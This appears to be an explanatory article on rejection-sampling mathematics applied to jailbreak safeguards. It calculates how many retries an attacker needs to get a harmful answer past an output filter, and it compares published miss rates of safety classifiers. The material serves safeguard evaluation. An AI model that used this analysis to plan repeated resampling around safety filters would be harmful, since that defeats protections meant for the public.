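# Resampling past an output filter: the expected number of attempts and what it says about jailbreak safeguards

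## Output filters and rejection sampling

An output filter is a classifier that checks a language model's answer and either passes it to the user or blocks it. AI companies use these filters to stop answers that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. After a block, the user can send the same prompt again, and because the model draws its answers partly at random, the second answer may differ from the first and may pass. Statisticians have used a similar loop, called rejection sampling, to generate random numbers since the middle of the twentieth century, and they can calculate exactly how many draws it takes on average.

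### How a language model draws an answer

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step with the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end.

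The randomness is a design choice. A program could always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), and then one prompt would give the same text every time. That text tends to be generic and repetitive, so developers sample instead, and they control how much chance enters with a setting called temperature, τ. The program divides each logit by τ before it computes the probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

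where uᵢ is the logit of token i. At τ = 1 nothing changes. In the four-word example τ = 0.5 lifts "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts "that" from 0.08 to 0.02, while τ = 0.1 gives "all" 0.95. High temperatures work the other way, and at τ = 100 all four words stand at about 0.25.

The expected number of attempts depends on temperature, because near zero the model gives almost the same output each time. Users cannot always set it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the sampling parameters as dropped in Claude Sonnet 5. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a request for a temperature of 0.1 returned an error because the model accepted only the default of 1. On models like these, the provider decides how random the sampling is.

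The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. A prompt therefore has a probability distribution over complete answers. Any particular long answer is very unlikely, but a kind of answer, such as a refusal, can be common. In a hypothetical example, a model might refuse a certain prompt in 90 draws out of 100, write something vague and harmless in 7, and write something harmful in 3.

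### Refusals, input filters and output filters

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an input designed to get around that training and obtain a harmful answer. Some jailbreaks work on only one question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reserves the term "universal jailbreak" for a prompting strategy that consistently gets past the safeguards on most of the target questions in a domain, such as chemical weapons.

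Because jailbreaks can defeat a model's training, providers add classifiers that work separately from the model's own refusals. An input filter checks the prompt, and an output filter checks the model's reply. The 2025 Anthropic system used one of each, and the company tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. With only the model's training as a defense, 86% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. These rates don't show how often a blocked prompt would succeed if someone sent it repeatedly.

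An input filter that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt will block a rejected prompt every time it is resubmitted, so retrying doesn't help. But a retry can get past an output filter, because the filter judges a new text each time. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the older input filter with an "exchange" classifier, which first assesses the prompt and then scores the answer in the context of that prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. Once the answer has begun, an exchange classifier can be treated here as an output filter, because its verdict depends on text that the model drew at random.

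This kind of filter scores each answer, and the designer picks the threshold score at which the filter blocks it. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs based on how often harmless answers would be blocked, choosing thresholds at which their first two systems would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

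Such filters are now routine. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every user request to Claude Fable models. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a different signal for each safeguard, so developers can tell which one stopped them: a classifier's block carries the label "refusal", a prompt that fails input validation returns an error code, and the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. An evaluator who counts attempts should separate the model's own refusals from the blocks, because a polite refusal contains nothing for the filter to block and gets through. With the invented prompt above, the first answer to get through would nearly always be a refusal.

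### The rejection-sampling algorithm

Rejection sampling uses draws from one distribution, the proposal q, to produce draws from another, the target p. It discards some of the draws from q, rejecting a larger share of those that q produces too often relative to p.

Rejection sampling is credited to the mathematician John von Neumann. *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (von Neumann, 1961), a reprint of George Forsythe's 1951 summary of von Neumann's symposium talk, gives the version with a uniform proposal. The method scales the target curve to fit under a height of 1, picks a random point in the box around it, and keeps the point's horizontal position if the point falls under the curve. Otherwise, it picks again. The chance of keeping a position is proportional to the curve's height there. One of his examples generates random points in a quarter circle by drawing points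 from the unit square and discarding those outside the arc, which leaves π/4 of them, or about 79%.

The general form allows any proposal distribution q that can produce every outcome the target p can. It needs a constant M, the smallest number for which p(y) ≤ M q(y) at every outcome y. M is called the envelope constant because, on a graph, M q(y) lies on or above p(y) everywhere, like an envelope. Some authors write c instead and call it the rejection constant.

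1. Draw an outcome y from q.
2. Accept y with probability p(y) / (M q(y)).
3. If y fails, discard it and go back to step 1.

The definition of M keeps the probability in step 2 from exceeding 1. M is at least 1 because p and q each sum to 1 over all outcomes, and it equals 1 only when the two distributions are identical.

The proof for outcomes one can list is short, and the lecture notes of Vats (2020), in *MTH 511a*, set it out in full. Take a single pass through the loop. The chance of drawing y and then accepting it is

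q(y) × p(y) / (M q(y)) = p(y) / M

The q(y) cancels, so the chance that a pass draws y and accepts it is p(y)/M. Summing over all y gives the chance that a pass ends in acceptance, which is 1/M because the p(y) sum to one. Given that a draw was accepted, the probability that it was y is therefore p(y)/M divided by 1/M, which is p(y). Accepted draws follow the target exactly, however poor the proposal; a poor proposal only makes sampling slower. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a paper on bias in language models' coin flips, gives the same argument for two outcomes, where M is the larger of the two ratios of p to q.

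How much time it costs follows from the 1/M. Each pass succeeds with that probability regardless of what came before, so for the first acceptance to fall on draw n, the first n − 1 draws must fail and the next must succeed:

P(N = n) = (1 − 1/M)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/M

The number of draws up to and including the first success follows a geometric distribution with success probability 1/M. The first draw always happens, and with probability 1 − 1/M it fails and the process starts over, so the expected number of draws E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − 1/M)E, which gives E = M. One of these draws is the success, so there are M − 1 rejections on average. Devroye (2006), in *Nonuniform Random Variate Generation*, gives the same expected number of draws and concludes that M must be kept small in practice.

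The number of draws in a single run can differ widely from the average. With M = 100, half of all runs succeed within 69 draws, but 37% need more than 100 and about 5% need more than 300. Earlier failures don't reduce the expected number of remaining draws, so someone who has failed 100 times still needs another 100 on average.

The algorithm stays correct if the program uses a constant larger than M, but the expected number of draws then equals that larger constant. In one example, Vats rounds the smallest valid constant, 2.373, up to 2.5 to be safe, so the algorithm takes an average of 2.5 draws instead of 2.373.

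### A worked example with three outcomes

Suppose a source produces A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the task is to produce A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. The ratios of target probability to source probability are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. The largest ratio, M, is 2.5, and dividing each ratio by M gives the acceptance probabilities.

| Outcome | Proposal q | Target p | p/q | Chance of acceptance | Draws in 1,000 | Accepted |
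|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 500 | 80 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 300 | 120 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 200 | 200 |

The loop accepts an average of 400 out of 1,000 draws, and the shares among those 400 are 20%, 30% and 50%, as they should be. The acceptance rate is 0.4, or 1/2.5, so getting an accepted draw takes 2.5 attempts on average, including 1.5 rejections. The chance of having no accepted draw after five attempts is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

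The loop rejects 60% of the Bs even though the source already produces B at the right rate. This is because the source produces too little C, so even when the loop keeps every C, it has to reject some of every other outcome to get the proportions right. M depends only on the outcome that the source undersupplies most.

### Does M count an attacker's attempts?

The model corresponds to the source and the filter to step 2, and an attempt is one answer that the model draws and the filter judges. The question is whether M is then the average number of attempts an attacker needs to get past the filter. If it were, a safeguard designer could state the filter's strength as one number with a known distribution around it. But a statistician chooses the target p and computes M from it, whereas nobody chooses a target for a filter, so we have to work out what target its verdicts imply.

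The proof also leans on conditions that a computer program meets by construction and a person at a keyboard may not.

- The distribution of answers has to stay fixed from one attempt to the next. Providers sometimes change it themselves. When a classifier blocks certain requests to a Claude Fable model, Anthropic's apps by default run the request again on a less capable model, and that answer comes from a different q.

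- The draws have to be independent, so that one failure says nothing about the next draw beyond what the fixed distribution already implies. Anthropic's developer guide warns that re-sending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal. Independent draws with a low chance of passing would produce that pattern, but so would attempts that tend to fail together, and the warning alone cannot separate the two.

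- The filter has to give one verdict on each complete answer. In Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* a block can come before the model has written anything or partway through the text, when the user may already have part of the answer.

- Nothing may carry over between draws. The algorithm discards a rejected outcome and starts again with the same q. A person who sees a block can reword the prompt, and a reworded prompt has its own distribution of answers and its own M.

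## When the expected number of attempts equals the envelope constant

Every output filter implies a target distribution, which we can derive in a few lines of algebra and then use to find the envelope constant M. For a common kind of filter, M equals the expected number of attempts until the filter passes any output, including a polite refusal. An attacker wants a harmful answer, and the expected number of attempts needed to get one can fall while M rises.

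The algebra assumes one fixed prompt, independent draws and one verdict on each complete answer.

### The target that a filter implies

Let q(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and a(y) the probability that the filter passes y. A single attempt produces y and gets it past the filter with probability q(y)a(y). The sum over all possible answers is the pass rate:

Z = Σ q(y) a(y)

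Z is the average of a(y), weighted by how often the model writes each answer. Among the answers that reach the user, the share of y is

p(y) = q(y) a(y) / Z

This is the implied target. Someone who resends a prompt until an answer passes gets a draw from p, whether or not anyone intended to sample from p. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) gives the same formula for a filter that screens a model's text for toxicity.

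M is the largest ratio of p(y) to q(y). That ratio is a(y)/Z, so

M = (largest a) / Z

where "largest" runs over the answers the model can actually write. Each attempt passes with probability Z, so the expected number of attempts is 1/Z. The two expressions differ only in the numerator. They are equal exactly when the largest a is 1, which means that at least one possible answer is certain to pass.

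A hard filter, such as a threshold classifier that always gives the same text the same score, meets this condition. It passes every answer that scores below the threshold and blocks the rest, so a(y) is always 0 or 1, and M equals 1/Z as long as the model can write something that passes.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) studies how to generate text that is guaranteed to meet a constraint. The simplest method it considers is to keep drawing from the model until a text passes a yes/no check. The purpose was harmless, but the checks were hard to pass. In one experiment, a 30-token text had to contain the word "amazing". About 0.23% of the model's texts passed, so each accepted text took roughly 435 draws on average. In another, a model had to finish a story with a gloomy opening, and an emotion classifier had to score the last sentence above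 0.98 for joy. About 0.5% passed, or one in 200. Like an output filter, this second check compares a classifier's score with a threshold.

In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a model for database test scripts that had to follow a strict grammar, and 2 of the 500 scripts did. That suggests an M of about 250, though two successes are too few for a reliable estimate.

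The formula for p also shows that a hard filter doesn't change the relative odds of the answers that pass. As Kim and colleagues point out, if one answer is 100 times as likely as another and both pass, it is still 100 times as likely after filtering. The same is true of harmful answers that the filter misses, and their share of the output rises slightly because the filter has removed other answers.

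### Filters that block partly at random

Some filters can give different verdicts on the same text. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2024) proposes a system in which several language-model checkers vote on each answer and send it back if enough of them disapprove. The votes are partly random, so a(y) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose three checkers each approve a plainly harmless answer 90% of the time, and two approvals are enough. The answer then passes with probability 0.972. If no answer is more likely to pass, the expected number of attempts is M/0.972, about 3% more than M.

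The gap grows with the amount of random blocking. If a hard filter passes half of all answers, M is 2 and a user needs two attempts on average. If the service also drops one answer in five for reasons unrelated to the text, Z falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the average rises to 2.5 attempts. M is still 2 because the random drops don't change the mix of answers that gets through.

In rejection-sampling terms, this filter uses a loose envelope. *Rejection sampling from shape-constrained distributions in sublinear time* (Chewi, Gerber and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for tight and loose envelopes alike, the mean number of draws is the total under the envelope divided by the total under the unscaled target. For an output filter, the envelope is q(y), which sums to 1, and the unscaled target is q(y)a(y), which sums to Z, so the mean is 1/Z for any filter. Users therefore need extra attempts when a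 filter blocks at random, just as Vats needed extra draws after rounding M up.

The toxicity filter in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* shows how far the expected number of attempts can exceed the envelope constant M. To avoid an endless loop, the filter accepts even toxic text with a tiny probability, such as one in a hundred million. For some prompts, it might then need a hundred million generations before accepting one. If every possible answer to a prompt is too toxic, all the answers pass at the same tiny rate. The accepted answers then have the same distribution as the model's own answers, so M is 1. An evaluator who reported M as the expected number of attempts would underestimate it by a factor of a hundred million.

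### Attempts until a harmful answer passes

The harmful rate h is the share of the model's answers to the prompt that are harmful, and the miss rate m is the share of those that the filter passes. The chance that one attempt yields a harmful answer that passes is

S = h × m

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. The model and the filter don't have to be independent, but h and m must describe the same prompt. The miss rate on a public test set may differ a lot from the miss rate on the answers to one particular prompt, so an evaluator has to estimate m for that prompt.

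The expected number of attempts until a harmful answer passes is 1/S. This is an envelope constant too, for a different target. Let the target contain only answers that are harmful and pass:

p(y) = q(y) a(y) / S if y is harmful, and 0 otherwise

The ratio of this target to q is a(y)/S for harmful answers. Its largest value is 1/S if some harmful answer is certain to pass, which is true for any hard filter that misses at least one harmful answer. The accept step now has two checks, because the attacker also discards harmless answers that pass the filter.

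The equality also fails here when the filter is random. Suppose two filters each have a miss rate of 1%. One always passes a particular 1% of the harmful answers and blocks the rest, while the other passes every harmful answer with probability 0.01. Attackers need the same number of attempts on average against both, 1/S. For the second filter, however, the largest a among harmful answers is 0.01, so the envelope constant is 0.01/S, a hundredth of the expected number of attempts. An evaluator who has h and m should therefore compute 1/S directly.

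### Attempts to reproduce a chosen distribution

Rejection sampling has the more demanding purpose of producing draws in chosen proportions. Suppose someone wants harmful answers distributed according to r(y). If a hard filter passes every answer in r, the expected number of attempts per accepted answer is the largest ratio of r(y) to q(y). If r includes an answer that the filter always blocks, no number of attempts is enough.

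This count can be very large. Suppose S is 0.0002, and 99% of the harmful answers the filter misses are short and 1% are long. If someone wants equal numbers of short and long answers, the ratio is about 2,500 for short answers and 250,000 for long ones, so each accepted answer takes 250,000 attempts on average. The loop discards about 99 of every 100 short harmful answers just to keep the numbers equal. The first harmful answer of either kind appears after 5,000 attempts on average.

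Nobody can get exact proportions more cheaply by accepting and rejecting draws in a cleverer order. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, prove this for any procedure whose decision to stop depends only on the draws it has seen so far. Let K be the number of draws the procedure examines, Xₖ the k-th draw, and A any set of answers. The procedure has to end in A with probability r(A), so

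r(A) = Σₖ P(K = k and Xₖ in A)
≤ Σₖ P(K ≥ k and Xₖ in A)
= Σₖ P(K ≥ k) × q(A)
= q(A) × E[K]

The third line holds because the event K ≥ k depends only on the draws before the k-th, which are independent of Xₖ. The last line holds because the probabilities P(K ≥ k) add up to E[K]. Dividing by q(A) gives E[K] ≥ r(A)/q(A) for every set A, so E[K] is at least the largest ratio.

The same inequality applies to an attacker who wants only one harmful answer. Let A be the set of harmful answers that a hard filter misses. An attacker who continues until success is certain to end with an answer in A, so r(A) = 1, while q(A) = S. If the prompt stays fixed and the draws are independent, the mean number of attempts is therefore at least 1/S under any stopping rule. Stopping at the first harmful answer that passes the filter achieves this minimum.

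Reproducing a chosen distribution of harmful answers therefore takes at least as many expected attempts as getting one harmful answer. The two numbers are equal only when the chosen distribution is the mix that the filter already lets through. Otherwise, the extra attempts only correct the proportions of different answers, and a person who needs a single answer doesn't need them because they can keep the first harmful answer they get. A designer who reported a large envelope constant for some ideal set of harmful answers as the strength of a filter would overstate that strength, possibly by a lot.

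Research on selecting among a model's answers treats the choice of rejection threshold as a trade-off. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), a large threshold requires many samples, while a small one biases the output because the sampler misses parts of the target. This bias is a problem for someone who trains or tunes a model with the samples, but not for an attacker.

*Uniform Race* (2026) proves a lower bound that links the two problems. If the ratio of target to proposal can be as high as C, any method that returns one of N draws has a worst-case error of at least (1 − 1/C)ᴺ. The proof uses a target with nearly all its weight on one outcome, which the proposal produces with probability 1/C. The error comes from runs in which all N draws miss that outcome. The attacker is in the same situation, with C = 1/S.

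Some attackers have stricter needs. If only the long answers in the example were useful, S would be 0.000002 and the average would be 500,000 attempts. The average is still 1/S, but with a narrower definition of "harmful", and an evaluator ought to argue about that definition.

### A worked example

Take a prompt with h = 0.02, and a filter with m = 0.01 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001. The pass rate adds the harmful answers that the filter misses to the harmless ones it passes:

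Z = 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.999 ≈ 0.979

The filter is hard, so M = 1/Z, or about 1.02, and the first answer nearly always passes. But S = 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so getting a harmful answer past the filter takes 5,000 attempts on average.

If a different prompt raises h to 0.9 while m stays the same, then Z = 0.009 + 0.0999, or about 0.109, and M is about 9.2. S is 0.009, so a harmful answer takes about 111 attempts on average.

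| Case | h | m | False-alarm rate | M | Attempts per harmful answer | Blocks per harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.02 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.02 | 5,000 | 104 |
| Prompt that raises h | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 9.2 | 111 | 99 |
| Original prompt, overcautious filter | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.04 | 5,000 | 2,549 |

M rises ninefold between the second and third rows, while the expected number of attempts falls by a factor of 45. M depends on how much of the model's output the filter removes. Kim and colleagues show that, for a yes/no check, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution and the filtered one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is −log Z, which equals log M for a hard filter. On the first prompt, the filter has little to remove, so M is close to 1. On the second, it blocks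 about 89% of the answers, so M is high, but a harmful answer still gets through once every 111 attempts on average. Treating a rising M as a sign of a stronger defense would therefore be a mistake, since the defense is weaker on the second prompt.

M can also mislead by rising when the attacker's task gets no harder. The overcautious filter in the last row blocks half of all harmless answers, which doubles M and would make the product miserable to use, but the attacker still needs 5,000 attempts.

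1/S is the product of 1/h and 1/m, which are 50 and 100 in the original case. The attacker has to draw an average of 50 answers to get a harmful one, mostly because the model refuses, and the filter multiplies that number by 100. A prompt that defeats the refusals lowers the first factor to about 1.1. The second factor stays at 100 if m doesn't change, but m may change, since a prompt that alters how the model writes can also alter what the classifier catches.

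An attacker needs thousands fewer attempts with the second prompt, but the number of blocks in the last column is almost the same for both prompts. The filter catches 99 harmful answers for every one it misses, whatever h is, and the original prompt adds about five false alarms.

A miss rate of 1% is an optimistic assumption about the filter. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), the safety classifiers Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard confidently passed 10.9% and 12.4% of the harmful responses in a human-labeled test set. At m = 0.11, the number of attempts falls from 5,000 to 455.

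### Mean, median and 95% budget

The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − S)ᴺ

Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this becomes the quantity that the literature calls ASR@N. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat every attempt on a request as a coin flip with a fixed chance of success, and let that chance differ between requests. For a single request with S = 0.0002 the formula gives these values:

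| Attempts | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 500 | 9.5% |
| 3,466 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 63% |
| 14,978 | 95% |
| 23,024 | 99% |

The median is about 3,470 attempts, well below the mean of 5,000, because long runs of failures pull the mean up. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of success needs about 15,000 attempts. The most likely outcome is success on the first attempt, because a later attempt can be the first success only if all the earlier ones failed.

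When the mean is 5,000 attempts, an attacker can succeed well before the 5,000th, as the table shows. A limit of 5,000 attempts per person would stop only 37% of people who kept trying until they succeeded or reached the limit. A limit of 500 would stop about 90%. If 1,000 people made just 50 attempts each, about ten of them would succeed.

The mean is the right figure for that last calculation, since 50,000 attempts in total, at one success per 5,000, gives ten expected successes. A provider can use it to estimate how many harmful answers will get through in a given volume of attempts. For a single determined attacker, the median and the 95% budget are more informative.

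For small S, the median is about 0.69/S, the 95% budget is about 3/S and the 99% budget is about 4.6/S. These figures come from an exponential approximation, which *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) states as a guarantee. The chance of an acceptance within n draws is at least 1 − e^(−n/M), so M × ln(1/δ) draws keep the chance of failure below δ. With M = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee gives 14,979 draws, one more than the exact answer.

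The choice of N can also change how safe a system looks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the example of an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once is about 60% after 90 attempts and about 98% after 400. The system is the same in each case, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its N.

### Recognizing the harmful answer

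An attacker can stop at the first harmful answer only if they recognize it. With the original prompt, about 4,900 harmless answers get past the filter for each harmful one. Most would be refusals, which are easy to discard, but answers that stay on topic and sound confident are harder to dismiss, even when they contain nothing useful.

An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much this matters. They sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each, with no output filter. Every request got at least one reply containing none of the usual refusal phrases, so by that measure the success rate was 100%. The rate was 50% according to a language-model judge that scored how specific and convincing the replies were, and about 42% according to an informal reading by one of the researchers. Some of the replies without refusal phrases were incoherent text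 with words from the request scattered through it. For about half of the requests, an attacker with only the phrase check would have stopped at a reply that the language-model judge scored as worthless.

Small error rates add up over many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers has a 39.5% chance of accepting at least one of 50 failed answers. In the 5,000-attempt example, the same checker would accept about 49 harmless answers for every harmful one. A checker can also miss real successes. If it recognizes 80% of harmful answers, the mean number of attempts rises from 5,000 to 6,250.

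The difficulty of checking an answer depends on the request. A user can test a program by running it, but someone who asks for a technical procedure and lacks the training to judge it may have no safe way to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so making 5,000 attempts is only part of the effort.

The same problem can make evaluators' estimates of S inaccurate. Feng and colleagues define a success by the verdict of a judge, usually another model, so the judge's mistakes affect the measured rate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones, which is good by most standards. For the answers that pass the filter in the original example, it would report a success about once every 860 attempts, when the true figure is once every 5,000. About 85% of its recorded successes would be harmless answers.

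## Measuring how often a harmful answer gets through

The expected number of attempts is 1/S, so any error in S makes the estimated number of attempts wrong too. If an evaluator records a miss rate of 1% when the true rate is 3%, an attacker needs only a third of the attempts the evaluator reports. S is also hard to measure by counting because it is small for any filter worth deploying.

### Counting answers to one prompt

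The most direct method needs a version of the system in which the filter scores every answer but blocks nothing. The evaluator picks a prompt, draws answers at the temperature that users get, has a judge label each one harmful or harmless, and notes what the filter would have done. Suppose 10,000 answers to one prompt come out like this:

| | Filter passes | Filter blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
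| Harmful | 6 | 194 | 200 |
| Harmless | 9,790 | 10 | 9,800 |

The harmful rate h is 200/10,000, or 0.02. The miss rate m is 6/200, or 0.03, and the false-alarm rate is 10/9,800, or about 0.001. S is 6/10,000, which gives an average of about 1,670 attempts. This estimate is based on only six missed answers, and the usual 95% interval for a count of six is 2.2 to 13.1, so the average could be anywhere from about 770 to 4,500 attempts.

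An outside tester who sees only what a user sees can estimate S by counting successes. But they can't read the blocked answers, so they can't estimate h and m separately or tell how much of the protection comes from the model and how much from the filter.

One answer per prompt isn't enough to estimate h. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five open-weight models. With a single greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random draws per request, the judge had found at least one harmful answer from Llama for 74.0% of the requests and from Qwen for 63.9%. They also found that innocent rewordings of a request can shift h by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate applies only to the exact wording tested.

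The false-alarm rate has to be measured on a different sample, because false alarms mostly affect ordinary users with ordinary prompts. Cunningham and colleagues ran their production system silently on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so the flag rate is a fair estimate of the false-alarm rate.

The refusal rate changes with the traffic. Two of their earlier systems, both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found a much larger shift in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*. They set a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. The system with the probe refused 26% of 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, compared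 with 8% with no filter.

### Moving the threshold

Harmful answers tend to get higher scores from a filter than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. For a threshold t,

m = share of harmful answers that score below t

false-alarm rate = share of harmless answers that score t or above

Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with centers 5.4 standard deviations apart. The middle row below is then the filter from the earlier worked example, with a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

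| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmless answers blocked per million | Attempts per harmful answer at h = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 4.5% | 100 | about 1,100 |

Moving from the middle row to the last blocks 900 fewer harmless answers per million, but it also cuts the attacker's expected number of attempts by a factor of 4.5. Real scores may not follow bell curves, especially in the tails, where the threshold lies, so a designer should measure the trade-off using logged scores.

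Existing filters sit at very different points. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, collected 417 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless one on the same topic. For six filters, they measured these rates on requests without any jailbreak:

| Filter | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 53% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 23% | 5% |
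| LlamaGuard | 4% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 3% | 12% |
| o3, a general model used as a detector | 1% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 100% |

PromptGuard flagged every request, so it had no misses. InjecGuard and LlamaGuard raised false alarms equally often, but InjecGuard's miss rate was 13 times LlamaGuard's, so a better classifier can lower the miss rate without raising more false alarms. The harmless requests were hard cases, such as one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, so the false-alarm rates would probably be lower on everyday traffic.

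### Tests of whole systems

Anthropic's 2025 test on 10,000 jailbreak prompts allows a rough estimate of m for a complete system. The success rate was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Dividing 4.4% by 86% gives 5.1%, the share of otherwise successful prompts that still got through. Anthropic also tested 5,000 real conversations and found that the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of about 19 conversations, which is too small to rule out chance.

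The 5.1% figure combines the effects of an input filter and an output filter, but only the output filter's result can change when the same prompt is retried. The figure is also an average over prompts, and a test that tries each prompt once can't show whether success rates differ between them. If 440 of the 10,000 prompts succeed every time and the rest never do, retrying a blocked prompt is pointless. If every prompt succeeds 4.4% of the time, anyone who keeps trying gets through after about 23 attempts on average.

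Xin and colleagues tested newer combinations of ten attacks, seven models and six filters. m can't be read directly from their tables, because the detection rate for answers is a share of all harmful requests, including the ones the model refused. One attack on Qwen2.5-7B produced no harmful answers, and LlamaGuard, o3 and the OpenAI moderation API flagged none of its answers. The filters were right to flag nothing, but subtracting the detection rate from 1 would give them a miss rate of 100%. To get m, an evaluator has to include only the answers that the judge marked as harmful.

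In the same study, Xin and colleagues attacked Mistral-7B behind the OpenAI moderation API. An attack that succeeded on 97.6% of requests without the filter succeeded on 28.4% with it. When they changed the attack to keep searching until an answer also passed the filter, the rate rose to 88.3%. These rates come after several rounds of prompt revision, so they don't convert into a miss rate per answer. But they suggest that a miss rate measured on attacks that ignore the filter can be far too low.

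### How many trials a small S requires

Suppose an evaluator makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. S could still be above zero, and the question is how far above. If S were equal to s, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − s)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of s at which that chance is 5%:

(1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05, so s ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Three hundred clean trials therefore support only the claim that S is below 1%. Supporting the claim that S is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean trials. If one trial succeeds, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the evaluator needs roughly 474,000 trials to support the same claim.

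Estimating S takes more data than bounding it. The relative error of a count is about one over its square root, so a 10% error requires about 100 successes. If S = 0.0002, getting that many successes takes about 500,000 answers.

Estimating h and m separately and multiplying them saves no work if the harmful answers come from the model being tested. Suppose h is known to be 0.02. To show that S is below 1 in 100,000, the evaluator has to show that m is below 0.0005, which takes 6,000 harmful answers with no misses. The model has to write 300,000 answers to produce that many harmful ones. The evaluator could get harmful answers faster from a model without safety training, but would then have to assume that the filter misses those answers at the same rate.

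Spreading the trials over many prompts weakens the result too. With 1,000 clean trials on each of 300 prompts, the bound of 1 in 100,000 applies to the average of S across the prompts. The bound for each prompt is 0.3%, and an attacker needs only one prompt that works. If S were 0.3% for one prompt and zero for the other 299, the average would be 1 in 100,000, but an attacker using that one prompt would need about 333 attempts on average.

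### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Several groups have found ways to estimate how often rare failures occur without sampling hundreds of thousands of answers. Most of these methods rely on a less safe version of the same model, for which the failures aren't rare.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They build the unsafe version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes it away from refusing. They sample from this version and correct for the change with weights. If q(y) is the probability that the original model writes answer y, and u(y) the probability that the unsafe version does, then the estimate from k samples is

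h ≈ (1/k) × the sum of q(y)/u(y) over the harmful answers among the samples

An answer that the unsafe version writes 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. This weighting gives the right h on average. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Summing only over harmful answers that also pass the filter would give S instead of h.

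The method needs the token probabilities of both models, so in practice it needs the weights. The unsafe version must also be able to write every harmful answer that the original can. It must not write any of them far too rarely, a failure that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage.

Suppose h is 0.0001 and half of it comes from a style of answer that the unsafe version produces only once in a million draws. A run of 500 samples will almost always miss that style and give an estimate of half the true h. About one run in 2,000 will include it, and because its weight is 50, that run's estimate will be a thousand times too high. This is a serious concern for estimates of S, since the answers that slip past a filter may well be unusual.

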